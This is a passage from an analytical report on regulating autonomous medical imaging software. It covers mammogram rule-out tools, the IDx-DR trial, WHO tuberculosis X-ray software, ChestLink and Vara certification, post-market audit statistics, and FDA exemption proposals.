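A trial with delayed reading would come closer to real use. The software removes the low-scoring exams, and radiologists read the rest and decide whom to recall. A week or two later, other radiologists read the removed exams and recall any woman whose images look suspicious. The trial would show how radiologists behave with a shorter list and, once the biopsies are done, how many detectable cancers were in the removed exams. Researchers would have this count within a few months instead of several years. A two-week delay is short compared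 with the extra five months Danish women waited between screens.

This design saves the clinic no reading time during the trial and can't measure the harm of leaving a cancer undiagnosed until the next screen. The count could also be too low, because radiologists who know they are reading only exams that software has cleared will expect to find nothing, and the Boston experiment suggests that readers miss more cancers when they expect fewer. Researchers could reduce this problem by mixing the removed exams into ordinary lists without marking them, or by adding test exams with known cancers, as the Boston researchers did.

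A clinic can limit the risk further by starting with a very low threshold. Denmark took a similar approach when it cut the number of readers from two to one, starting with exams scoring up to 5 and extending this to 7 after about six months. In a delayed-reading trial, each increase could depend on the count from the previous step.

Such a trial would be large but feasible. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 removed exams contains a detectable cancer, the trial would need about 30,000 removed exams with no such cancer among them. It would have to screen about 83,000 women if the software removed exams at the rate Mirai did at its cautious threshold in San Francisco. Bad software would fail much sooner. About seven of every 10,000 exams Mirai removed contained cancers that radiologists had caught, so the delayed readers would probably start finding such cancers within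 the first few thousand removed exams.

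## Software already authorised to decide alone

Since September 2026, a Berlin company has been able to sell software in Europe that can leave a woman's mammogram unread, which no trial described so far has done. Three earlier decisions led up to this one. The FDA authorised software called IDx-DR for diabetic eye disease in 2018, the World Health Organization (WHO) endorsed software for reading tuberculosis X-rays in 2021, and software for normal chest X-rays received a European certificate in 2022. The evidence behind the four decisions ranges from a prospective trial with an independent reference standard to files that the public can't see.

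### Diabetic eye disease in American primary care

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if doctors find it too late. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye exams as often as recommended, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

IDx-DR moves the test to the family doctor's office. Staff take two photographs of each eye, and the software looks for "more than mild" retinopathy, the level at which guidelines recommend a specialist's evaluation. It then recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). If the photographs are too poor, it gives neither answer, and the doctor should retest or refer the patient, according to the label.

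The maker, IDx, paid for the trial, and the FDA advised on its design. In the first half of 2017, ten primary care practices enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. An outside contractor locked the software and kept the results from the company until the trial ended. Partway through, the practices began to seek out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar so that the trial would include enough cases of retinopathy.

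The reference standard was unusually good. At the same visit, a certified photographer took a scan to measure retinal thickness and used a different camera to take wide-angle stereo photographs, which covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's images. Three experienced readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without knowing the software's result. The comparison could therefore reveal disease that was barely visible in the software's images. In the FDA submission for Annalise's chest X-ray software, by contrast, the radiologists who set the reference standard read the same images that the software analysed.

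An independent standard can change the result a good deal. An almost identical version of the software reached a sensitivity of 97% in an earlier laboratory test, in which experts graded the same photographs that the software analysed. In the primary care trial, sensitivity was 87%. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the fall to better reference images, novice photographers and less selected patients.

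The analysis covered 819 patients. The software flagged 173 of the 198 who had the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't. Corrected for the extra high-risk patients, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%).

The paper reports that both figures beat preset goals of 85% and 82.5%, but the statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%, so the trial did not establish that the true value is above 85%. The reading centre had no complete grading for 40 patients. If the software had been wrong about every one of them, its sensitivity would have fallen to 80.7%, which would still have passed the test.

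A 13% miss rate is more tolerable in screening for diabetic eye disease than in software that removes mammograms from review, where it would be far too high. Most of the disease that IDx-DR missed did not yet threaten sight, and it flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed disease that did. Patients with a negative result should also be tested again within a year. Ophthalmologists examining eyes directly miss many cases too, with sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% in three earlier studies that measured them against the same grading scale.

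The trial consisted of a single visit, so it could not show whether referred patients went to a specialist, whether a test the next year would catch disease missed the first time, or whether the screening saved anyone's sight. It also wasn't designed to cover other eye diseases. Eleven patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software flagged only five of them. A patient who takes a negative result to mean their eyes are healthy might skip an exam that would have found glaucoma, and the label warns against this.

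The FDA granted De Novo authorisation on 11 April 2018, three months after IDx applied. The agency's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, created a new device type with its own special controls, now listed in section 886.1100 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A maker must test its software under the expected conditions of use and report sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values with confidence intervals. It must also measure how much the results vary between operators and cameras. IDx had done this with 24 people and 240 sets of images, and the results agreed 99.6% of the time. Other controls require a training programme, a test of whether the training works, and a protocol that defines which changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The controls do not set a minimum sensitivity or require accuracy checks after sale.

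Competitors could then use the 510(k) route, but they have still run prospective studies. AEYE Health tested its product, AEYE-DS, on 531 people for its 2022 clearance. The acceptance limits were 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, and the product achieved 93.0% and 91.4% (Innolitics, *AEYE-DS*). AEYE Health has since published three prospective studies covering more than 1,200 patients (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*).

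The FDA has asked for less evidence when only the software changed. In 2022 it cleared an updated IDx-DR based on the software's results on images from the original trial, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*. But *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes how the company enrolled new patients at eight practices, again with FDA advice on the design, when it paired its software with a handheld camera that takes one photograph per eye. A maker of rule-out software could therefore reasonably expect to need a prospective study for the first version or a new type of image, and to use stored exams for modest updates.

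### Tuberculosis X-rays

WHO advises governments but does not license products. Many of those governments run tuberculosis programmes in places with few or no radiologists. WHO (2021) recommended that software may replace human readers of chest X-rays for tuberculosis in people aged 15 and over, both in screening and in triage, which here means sorting people who come to a clinic with symptoms or risk factors. The recommendation is conditional, so countries should weigh it against local circumstances, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

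The evidence came from three independent evaluations of three products that all had a CE mark by January 2020. According to WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*, the evaluators ran the software on libraries of X-rays that developers had not been able to use. WHO's expert panel judged the results without knowing the brands. The reference standard was a laboratory test for the bacteria, so a case could count as tuberculosis even if nobody could see it on the X-ray. In this respect the evidence was better than most of what radiology companies submit.

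The evaluators set each product's threshold to catch 90% of tuberculosis cases, then compared its specificity with that of people reading the same X-rays. They could not pool the results, but the ranges overlapped heavily, and the panel concluded that there was little difference between software and humans.

The evaluators chose the thresholds to fit the data, so the 90% was an assumption, not a finding. A screening programme has to choose its threshold before it knows who is ill. Four years later, Scott (2025) still considered the right threshold unclear for community screening, where disease is less common than among clinic patients.

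A positive result from the software leads to a laboratory test, and the patient should not start treatment until that test confirms tuberculosis. This protects people against false alarms but doesn't help those the software has cleared, because they don't normally get the laboratory test. If 100 of 10,000 people screened had tuberculosis, software with 90% sensitivity would wrongly clear 10 of them.

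WHO accepted this mainly because the alternative is often worse. Where no trained reader is available, a programme may be unable to use X-rays at all, and would then find none of the 100 this way. Elsewhere, general practitioners without radiology training read the images. The panel thought they might be less skilled than the readers in the evaluations, in which case the comparison understates the software's benefit.

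The panel had no data on whether the products could distinguish tuberculosis from other conditions, and it listed their inability to detect other lung disease as a drawback. A person with an early lung tumour could therefore get a negative result and never learn that the scan had not been checked for tumours. The recommendation also excludes side views and may not apply to tuberculosis outside the lungs.

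By 2024 all three products had newer versions, and many competitors had appeared. WHO invited makers to submit their software for testing on an independent platform run by FIND, a diagnostics organisation in Geneva. Six products met WHO's standards, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), though WHO still does not recommend such software for children under 15. The guideline in WHO (2025) keeps the original recommendation, which remains conditional. Testing on FIND's platform has an advantage over the American and European arrangements, where the maker normally supplies its own test results, because every product faces the same X-rays and the makers do not control them.

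### How Europe certifies a device

The European Union sorts medical devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Both European products discussed here are in class IIb, which MedTech Dive describes as medium to high risk. Under the current regulation, the class of diagnostic software depends on the worst harm a wrong decision could cause. Software is in class IIb if it could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A missed breast cancer can kill, so there is an argument for class III, as there is in the United States for premarket approval over De Novo.

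A class IIb device needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. The maker chooses and pays the notified body. The notified body audits the maker's quality system and examines technical documents, including a clinical evaluation that sets out the evidence for the device. Makers of class III devices usually have to run their own clinical investigation, but a class IIb maker can rely on existing data if the notified body considers them sufficient.

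Very little of the evidence behind a European certificate becomes public. EU law requires a published summary of safety and clinical performance for class III and implantable devices, but not for non-implantable class IIb devices, and the notified body's assessment is confidential. Outsiders can learn that a certificate exists and roughly what it covers, but usually not which studies persuaded the notified body or what miss rate it would accept. Anyone can read the FDA's summary for IDx-DR and object to its targets, but someone objecting to a European certificate would have to rely on whatever studies the company or outside researchers chose to publish.

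### Normal chest X-rays

The Lithuanian company Oxipit received a class IIb certificate for ChestLink in March 2022, according to DOTmed's *Oxipit awarded CE mark for first autonomous AI medical imaging application* (2022). ChestLink is a full rule-out device because it writes the final report for chest X-rays that it rates as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to a radiologist.

AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI* reported that, before certification, Oxipit had run its software on more than 500,000 X-rays at pilot sites and claimed a sensitivity of 99% with no clinically relevant errors. At those sites, the software produced preliminary reports under supervision. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* recommends that each new hospital follow the same path, starting with its own past X-rays, then using supervised reports,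 and only then letting the software report alone.

In *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings*, Keski-Filppula and colleagues (2022) tested ChestLink on 9,579 past X-rays from primary care patients in Oulu, Finland. It cleared 1,701, including 156 in which the original radiologist had reported something abnormal. Two radiologists on the research team reviewed these 156 and judged 147 of the findings to be insignificant, over-diagnosed or otherwise unremarkable. The other nine were four slightly enlarged hearts, four faint opacities in the lungs and one small collection of fluid. Counting only these nine as misses, sensitivity was 99.8%.

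The second look could only improve the software's score, because the team reread only X-rays that ChestLink had cleared and a radiologist had called abnormal. If all 156 counted as misses, sensitivity would be about 97%. Many of the 147 findings were surely trivial, such as healed rib fractures, but the team also classed findings as insignificant if they were visible only from the side, because the software could not yet analyse side views. Where ChestLink and the original report agreed that an X-ray was normal, the team checked the report's wording, not the image, so it could not find disease that both had missed. Keski-Filppula and colleagues had no CT scans or follow-up to settle doubtful cases. One of them worked for Oxipit, which also supplied the software that sorted the written reports.

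The Danish study *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) used a stricter standard by having three chest radiologists label X-rays from 1,529 patients at four hospitals. The tool, which AuntMinnie identifies as ChestLink, flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays and 616 of the 617 that the radiologists labelled critical. The critical X-ray it missed showed a subtle sign of pneumonia, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*.

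The hospitals' own reports were less sensitive, at 72.3% for abnormal X-rays and 93.5% for critical ones. The first figure may understate what the radiologists noticed, since they might have seen a harmless old change and left it out of the report. The second figure means that the reports on 39 critical X-rays did not reflect the problem, which is harder to explain and is probably the best evidence in ChestLink's favour.

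However, the software cleared only 130 of the Danish X-rays, and 10 of those (7.7%) were abnormal, compared with 0.5% in Oulu. More of the Danish patients were ill, but this explains only a small part of the gap. The definition of "abnormal" probably matters more. If Oulu had counted all 156 disputed X-rays as abnormal, its figure would have been 9.2%. Before setting a maximum miss rate for chest X-rays, a regulator would have to decide which findings a radiologist must report. Breast screening largely avoids this problem because a biopsy can settle whether a woman has cancer.

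A larger British study, presented at a conference, compared ChestLink's results with 82,761 clinical reports in Birmingham. ChestLink cleared 9,821 X-rays. Its result differed from the clinical report for 426 of them, and the researchers considered 15 of these differences clinically significant (AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*). The software cleared about 12% of the X-rays in Birmingham, 18% in Oulu and 9% in Denmark, well below the "up to 30%" that Oxipit mentions.

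All three studies used X-rays that clinicians had already reported, so none followed patients whose X-rays nobody had read. The wider literature is not much stronger. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of various products and found that only two were prospective. In one study of about a million X-rays, the software cleared 99.8% and missed a third of the abnormal ones. The review rated the Danish study at high risk of bias, partly because its patients did not represent a general population. It still concludes that such software is ready for clinical use, but that conclusion deserves some caution because the larger of the two prospective studies, which reported nearly perfect accuracy, came from Vasilev's own group.

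### Normal mammograms

Vara announced its certificate on 2 September 2026 (Ofonagoro, 2026, *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review*). The certificate covers only organised screening, so it excludes women with symptoms. At least one radiologist must read every exam the software does not clear.

The company already held a related certificate. In October 2025, Vara (2025) announced that its software could serve as an independent second reader and credited the approval to the German study PRAIM. A programme that used both functions might have only one radiologist read the suspicious exams and none read the rest.

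The Next Web objected that PRAIM had tested a different mode of use, in which two radiologists still read every exam. It did not call the certificate unsound, but it warned screening programmes to keep the distinction in mind. It also noted that Vara had not named the notified body. The objection about the mode of use also applies to the 2025 certificate, because the software in PRAIM supported the two human readers without replacing either.

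The objection is correct, but PRAIM is still relevant. Like the Norwegian simulation on a million exams, it suggests that the exams Vara's software labels normal contain few cancers that radiologists can find. This evidence is indirect because radiologists had read all of those exams. Vara may have given the notified body further, unpublished data.

In its announcement, Vara argues that the performance of algorithms was never the main obstacle, which does not directly answer the objection. Vara says software that does well in a study can perform worse with new machines, clinics and age groups, so its everyday performance matters more than one past result. It says the certificate rested on a monitoring system that returns a clinic to full human reading if the figures leave set limits. According to The Next Web, Vara's technology chief cited seven years of such monitoring in support.

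Vara's seven years of monitoring data are a good answer to concerns that the software will deteriorate, but they are weak evidence of what happens when no radiologist reads an exam. Radiologists were still reading the monitored exams until the certificate, so the data leave the same gap as PRAIM.

### Screening rules and the EU AI Act

A CE mark allows a company to sell a device, but screening programmes don't have to use the device, and national rules on who must read a mammogram still apply. Vara acknowledges that some guidelines do not yet permit autonomous reporting and does not expect programmes to switch immediately.

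When no product could assess mammograms without a radiologist, guideline committees had little reason to write rules for that use. Such a product now exists, but no trial has tested it in its certified mode. A committee could allow programmes to use it only in a study, such as a trial with delayed reading. Vara expects its certificate to make prospective research on autonomous use easier.

The EU's AI Act treats AI in medical devices of this kind as high-risk, and its Article 14 requires makers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, disregard its output and stop it. Hospitals that use the system must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

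It is unclear what this means for a mammogram that nobody reads. Hovda and colleagues took the Act to rule out removing an exam from both readers. Vara interprets it as requiring a human "on the loop", someone who supervises the system as a whole and can intervene. Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk and the system's autonomy but does not require a person to check each medical result, which seems to allow Vara's interpretation. But a supervisor who sees only weekly figures cannot disregard the output for a particular woman, so a strict authority might still object.

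The question doesn't have to be settled yet, because the EU has postponed the Act's oversight duties for AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028, according to The Next Web. MedTech Dive nevertheless reported that the monitoring system had helped Vara meet the oversight requirement, and the company's own post treats that requirement as already in force.

### Why the evidence differed

The published studies allow a rough comparison of how often patients the software cleared had the disease. The comparison leaves out tuberculosis because WHO's evaluators set the sensitivity themselves.

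| Software and study | Exams cleared | Disease among them | Per 1,000 cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, US trial | 581 | 25 | 43 |
| ChestLink, Oulu | 1,701 | 9 | 5 |
| ChestLink, Denmark | 130 | 10 | 77 |
| ChestLink, Birmingham | 9,821 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Vara, PRAIM AI group | 154,891 | 20 | 0.13 |

The rows count different things. The IDx-DR trial deliberately included high-risk patients, the Danish figure includes minor abnormalities, and the PRAIM figure leaves out cancers that radiologists also missed. Even so, the device with the strongest evidence has one of the highest rates of missed disease. The authorising bodies evidently did not ask for evidence in proportion to how often the software would be wrong.

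This is partly because good evidence was easy to collect for diabetic eye disease. About 24% of the patients in the IDx-DR trial had the disease, so 819 people included 198 cases, and experts could determine who had it from better images taken the same day. A breast screening trial would need about 28,000 women to find 198 cancers at a prevalence of 0.7%, and it would have to follow the apparently healthy women for a year or more. The FDA could require IDx to run a prospective trial without stopping the product. The same requirement would cost a maker of mammography software far more, though the need for such a trial is at least as great.

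The systems also differed in what patients would get without them. Many of the patients IDx-DR was meant for were getting no eye exam, and many tuberculosis programmes had nobody to read their X-rays. In those settings the software adds a test, and even a mediocre one can find disease that would otherwise go unnoticed. In European breast screening, two radiologists already read every exam, so letting software clear an exam removes a working safeguard. The shortage of readers justifies WHO in acting on low-certainty evidence, but a well-staffed screening programme doesn't have that justification. If anything, Vara and Oxipit should have needed stronger evidence than IDx, but the public evidence for them is weaker.

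That doesn't prove that the notified bodies were lax, since their files are closed, but it does make a European certificate weak evidence for anyone else. An American company could not expect the FDA to accept Vara's certificate as a demonstration of safety, although the agency might well accept data from clinics that used the product.

IDx-DR is a more useful precedent for such a company because it shows that the FDA is willing to put software that decides alone into class II, even if its sensitivity is well short of perfect. But the agency had a trial conducted in the kind of clinic and with the kind of staff that would use the device, and its reference standard was better than the images the software analysed. An equivalent mammography trial would have to take place in American clinics where a single reader interprets each mammogram, and continue long enough to count interval cancers.

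## Checking performance after authorisation

A trial or simulation tests one version of the software on particular X-ray machines and patients. All of these can change after sale, so a rule-out device that was safe when a regulator authorised it can later remove more scans that show cancer from radiologist review.

### Why performance changes

Mammography machines process the raw X-ray signal into an image, and each manufacturer does this differently. When a clinic buys a new machine, or updates the software on an old one, the AI may receive images unlike those in its training data. The group of women being screened can also change, and Vara points out that European screening programmes are inviting new age groups.

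A new version of the AI may miss different cancers from the last. A clinic can also change the threshold, as Denmark did when it gradually let more exams be read by only one radiologist. Even with a fixed threshold, the share of exams removed can change if the AI's scores drift, as they did in the silent test in London.

RSNA (2026) reported that many radiology practices find AI models perform worse than expected on their own patients. Accuracy can also decline without any change to the code, and research on medical images suggests that this decline is hard to detect, according to the National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026).

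### One product on three machines

A Swiss study published in August 2026 shows how much the mammography machine can affect an AI's performance. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues ran iCAD's ProFound AI on 22,673 exams from six screening sites in the canton of St. Gallen. The software scores each exam from 0 to 100. A threshold of 23 gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity across all the exams.

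| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Median score, all exams | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, cancers found at screening | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Exams scoring below 23 | 76.5% | 77.3% | 95.0% |
| Detected cancers scoring below 23 | 2 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 12 of 33 |

The software scored more than a third of the cancers imaged on the Philips machine below the threshold, compared with 5% of those imaged on the other two machines. The Philips group included only 33 cancers, but a gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in scores remained after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and other characteristics of the women.

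iCAD sells this software to assist radiologists, and the study tested it as a way to decide whom to recall. But the same scores show what could happen with removal. If a programme removed every exam scoring below 23, about 22 of every 10,000 removed Philips exams would show a cancer that radiologists had found, compared with 2 of every 10,000 removed Siemens exams. A real programme would probably choose a lower threshold, but the machines would still differ. A cutoff that removed half of the Siemens exams would remove more than three-quarters of the Philips ones.

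Setting a separate threshold for each machine helped only partly. With thresholds of 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips, the software flagged 12.7% of exams instead of 18.6%, and cancers missed on Philips exams fell from 12 to 8. Blum and colleagues conclude that a programme may have to stop using AI on some machines. They chose these thresholds on the same exams they used to measure accuracy, so results on new exams might be worse.

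The researchers suspect that the training data included too few Philips images. An iCAD executive told them that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but the company has not published the details. Differences in image processing could also be responsible.

The software had a CE mark and a licence for all three machines, but the screening programme and its radiologists did not know at first that the scores differed so much. So a clinic can't assume that authorised software works equally well on every machine it is licensed for.

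### The loss of feedback

The Swiss researchers could count the 12 missed Philips cancers because radiologists had read those exams and recalled the women. When radiologists read every exam, a biopsy can expose the software's mistake within weeks. If the software removes an exam from review, nobody recalls the woman, and the clinic's records show a normal result.

The clinic's figures for the exams that radiologists read can look normal even when the software is removing more exams that show cancer. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women a year. The software removes 30,000 exams, 30 of which show cancer, and radiologists find 600 cancers among the rest. If the software starts removing 60 exams with cancer a year instead of 30, radiologists will find about 570 cancers. But chance alone can move a yearly count of 600 by almost 50 in either direction, so the programme couldn't tell from the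 lower count that the software had got worse.

### Rereading a random sample

The obvious remedy is for radiologists to reread some of the removed exams. If the programme rereads a random 5%, they read 1,500 exams, which takes 25 hours at a minute each. The expected number of cancers in the sample is

30 × 0.05 = 1.5

If the miss rate doubles, the expected number of cancers in the sample rises to 3. With an unchanged miss rate, the sample would contain four or more cancers in about 7% of years and five or more in about 2%. To keep false alarms below 5%, the programme would therefore have to set the alarm at five cancers, and it would then detect a doubled miss rate in only 18% of years. With a doubled miss rate, the sample would still contain one cancer or none in one year out of five.

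To have a roughly 80% chance of detecting a doubling, the programme would need to reread about 9,000 exams, in which about nine cancers would be expected. That is 30% of the exams the software removed, so the audit would use up 30% of the reading time saved. At 1,500 exams a year, it would take six years.

Ten programmes of this size could pool their samples and reach the target within a year. But pooling could hide a fault that affects only one clinic or one make of machine.

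Random rereading is much better at catching a large failure. If the miss rate rose tenfold, roughly the gap between the Siemens and Philips machines, the sample would contain about 15 cancers and would almost certainly trigger the alarm. This calculation assumes that the radiologists find every cancer in the sample, but in practice they will miss some.

### Looking where cancers are more likely

A programme could find more cancers for the same effort by rereading exams that scored just below the threshold. In the San Francisco simulation, Mirai would have removed 30 detected cancers from radiologist review at a threshold of 0.05, and 12 of them scored above 0.04.

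An audit of only the removed exams near the threshold can't find cancers that the software scores very low, and those may be its worst mistakes. It also can't estimate the overall miss rate, because exams near the threshold aren't typical of all removed exams.

Combining the two methods solves part of this problem. Suppose radiologists reread 1,000 of the 5,000 highest-scoring removed exams and 500 of the other 25,000. If half of the 30 cancers are in the first group, they should find about 3.3 cancers, more than twice as many as in a random sample of the same size. The programme can then estimate the total as

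cancers removed = *a*/0.20 + *b*/0.02

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of cancers found in the higher- and lower-scoring groups. The estimate is unbiased if radiologists find every cancer in the sample, but it is jumpy, because a single cancer in the lower-scoring group adds 50 to the total.

### Cancer registries

A programme can also link its screening records to a cancer registry and count later diagnoses among women whose exams the software removed. This covers every removed exam and can reveal cancers that the rereading radiologists would have missed too.

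The results take years because they depend on interval cancers and the next screening round. Blum and colleagues used exams from 2022 and 2023, but at the time of their analysis the registry had complete data only for cancers diagnosed within one year of screening.

Registry counts also mix the software's mistakes with cancers that nobody could have found. In the Norwegian simulation with 70% of exams removed, the removed exams included 107 cancers that radiologists had detected and 625 that were diagnosed between screens even though radiologists had read the exams. If the software removed twice as many detectable cancers, and all of them were diagnosed before the next screen, the total would rise only 15%, from 732 to 839. Radiologists would have to review the old images to find out which cancers were visible.

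### Score distributions

Tracking the software's scores is the fastest check because it doesn't require knowing who has cancer. The programme records the share of exams removed on each machine and looks for changes. In the Swiss study, 23.5% of Siemens exams scored 23 or higher, compared with 5% of Philips exams. In 200 exams, that would be 47 compared with 10, a difference a busy clinic could notice within days.

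This method mostly measures how the software scores healthy women, who make up more than 99% of those screened. If the programme has 700 cancers among its 100,000 exams and the software suddenly scores all of them below the threshold, the share of exams removed rises only from 30% to 30.7%. The scores can also change for harmless reasons, such as the programme starting to invite a different age group.

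A programme should use score tracking to catch technical faults, rereading to catch large rises in missed cancers, and registry data to measure the long-term effect. But in a programme that screens 100,000 women a year, only rereading would reliably reveal a doubled miss rate within a year, and radiologists would have to reread nearly a third of the removed exams.

### Vara's monitoring system

Vara's monitoring system, ATMON, tracks changes in mammography machines, the technical health of the system, and cancer detection rates, recall rates and daily performance signals at each site. According to VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), ATMON works in real time and also sets each site's operating point, which determines how many exams the software removes.

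If any of these signals moves outside set limits, the site returns to full reading by radiologists. Vara's announcement gives no figures for the limits, so outsiders can't tell how large a problem would trigger that return. It also doesn't mention rereading a sample of the removed exams.

ATMON should be good at catching sudden technical problems. A new machine that shifted the scores would change the share of exams removed, and the system also records hardware changes directly. It could have caught the scoring problem in London or the coding error in Aberdeen.

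A gradual rise in missed cancers will take much longer to detect. In PRAIM, the German study of Vara's software, radiologists found 20 cancers among the exams the software labelled normal, about 1.2% of all cancers found in the AI group. If a clinic removed such exams from radiologist review and the miss rate then doubled, the doubling would lower its cancer detection rate by only about 1.2%. An average PRAIM site found roughly 150 cancers a year, which can vary by 16% in either direction by chance.

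Pooling data from all of Vara's sites would help, but detecting a 1.2% fall in detection with 80% probability would still require about 43,000 cancers, or nearly seven million exams. Vara's software processes more than 250,000 exams a month, so collecting that many would take over two years, even if every site removed exams and nothing else affected detection.

Returning to full reading protects only women screened after the alarm. If a site discovers that the software has been faulty for two months, radiologists should read the exams the software removed in that time. To do this, the site needs a record of which exams nobody read and which software version and threshold it was using.

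### What the FDA can require

One way the FDA deals with changes after sale is the predetermined change control plan, in which a maker's original application describes future software updates and how the maker will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new application each time. A plan for a rule-out device could require the maker to test each new version on a fixed number of archived scans with cancer and set a limit on how many it may miss.

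Such plans cover changes the maker intends to make. They don't by themselves reveal that a clinic has bought a new machine or that its patients have changed. They also can't turn triage software into a rule-out device. RSNA supports these plans but objects that they are voluntary and that makers don't apply them consistently.

The FDA can also require studies after a device goes on sale. For class II devices, the special controls can include post-market surveillance and patient registries, according to the notice published by govinfo. If the FDA instead chose premarket approval for rule-out software, it could make approval conditional on a further study. Under section 522 of the device law, it can order surveillance of a device already on sale if the device's failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. These orders generally cover up to 36 months, barely enough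 time to enrol women and follow them through a two-year screening interval.

The agency's adverse-event database, MAUDE, is less useful here. Manufacturers, importers and health facilities must report certain problems to it, and clinicians and patients can report voluntarily. The American College of Radiology (2026) considers MAUDE inadequate for radiology AI because it depends on complaints. A radiologist who disagrees with the software usually writes the radiology report without filing a complaint. With a rule-out device, no radiologist sees the removed scan, so none can disagree with the software. To report a missed cancer, someone would have to diagnose it later, look up the earlier exam and discover that no radiologist had read it.

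The FDA's general approach is to oversee AI devices throughout their life cycle. Its 2021 action plan emphasised monitoring in real use, and draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that makers explain in their applications how they will monitor performance. New quality system rules took effect on 2 February 2026, but the American College of Radiology still wanted the FDA to clarify how they apply to issues such as drift and retraining. None of this sets a minimum audit size or a maximum miss rate for software that removes scans.

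### The 2021 exemption proposal

Some companies and officials have argued that monitoring devices after sale could replace part of the FDA's review before sale. On 15 January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, proposed ending 510(k) review for 84 types of device. According to AuntMinnie, the list included AI and software that detects abnormalities on lung CT scans.

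HHS argued that review was expensive and slow and might bring no safety benefit for some devices. Its *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* counted ten years of MAUDE reports for 184 types of device and found fewer than 100 reports for 110 of them and none for 35.

According to the same document, MAUDE can't show how often a problem occurs, because problems are underreported and the database doesn't record how often each device is used. This is a serious flaw, and it is worst for diagnostic software, because a patient may never learn that software contributed to a missed diagnosis, whereas a broken ventilator is hard to overlook.

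HHS and the FDA withdrew the proposal on 16 April 2021, after a change of administration. FDA's *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2021) criticised the proposal for relying only on adverse-event counts and found no evidence that HHS had consulted the FDA. The withdrawal notice, quoted in Mintz (2021), adds that such data omit recalls and may show little or nothing about whether a device is effective.

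### The Harrison.ai petition

The idea returned in October 2025, when the consulting firm Rubrum Advising filed a petition on behalf of Harrison.ai, an Australian maker of radiology AI. This more careful proposal would have let a company with an earlier 510(k) clearance sell certain new products without another review if it monitored them after sale.

The petition covered triage software and software that marks abnormalities, characterises them, or does both. Carey explains in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* that a company would have needed an earlier triage clearance to sell new triage software without review. A clearance for any one of the other three types would have been enough for all three. Makers would also have had to provide training and sell only to sites whose users could interpret the images without the software.

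So the petition concerned software that assists radiologists or reorders their lists. It did not ask the FDA to exempt software that removes scans.

#### Comments for and against

The FDA received 48 comments, and most opposed the petition. Lunit, whose software the Danish simulation had tested, supported it. As Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* reports, Lunit argued that repeating the review for every minor update or new type of lesion adds little safety for an experienced company but raises costs and delays access. Quibim, another AI company, complained that the current rules push makers towards products that detect a single finding, although radiologists look for many at once.

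RSNA opposed the petition. It warned that radiology AI failures can be silent, appearing as missed findings or late diagnoses instead of an obvious malfunction. It also considered monitoring after sale too underdeveloped to replace review. A patient group and the Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations, also opposed the petition, as did RevealDx, an AI company that had just won an FDA clearance.

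The American College of Radiology mainly set out conditions in case the FDA granted the petition. It wanted makers to take part in an independent national registry that compares how devices perform at different sites. It also warned that clinics receive no dedicated payment for checking AI and that small practices may be unable to do it. The college runs such a registry, so it has an interest in the proposal, but independent data would address a weakness of letting makers monitor themselves.

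Lunit's argument is reasonable for minor updates, though change control plans already cover many of them. It is much weaker for new products. A company that has built a good detector of collapsed lungs may have little experience with brain scans or mammograms, and its next product may need different data and a different reference standard.

#### Why the FDA refused

The FDA rejected the petition on 1 April 2026 in a 16-page letter. The law treats a petition of this kind as granted if the agency doesn't respond within 180 days.

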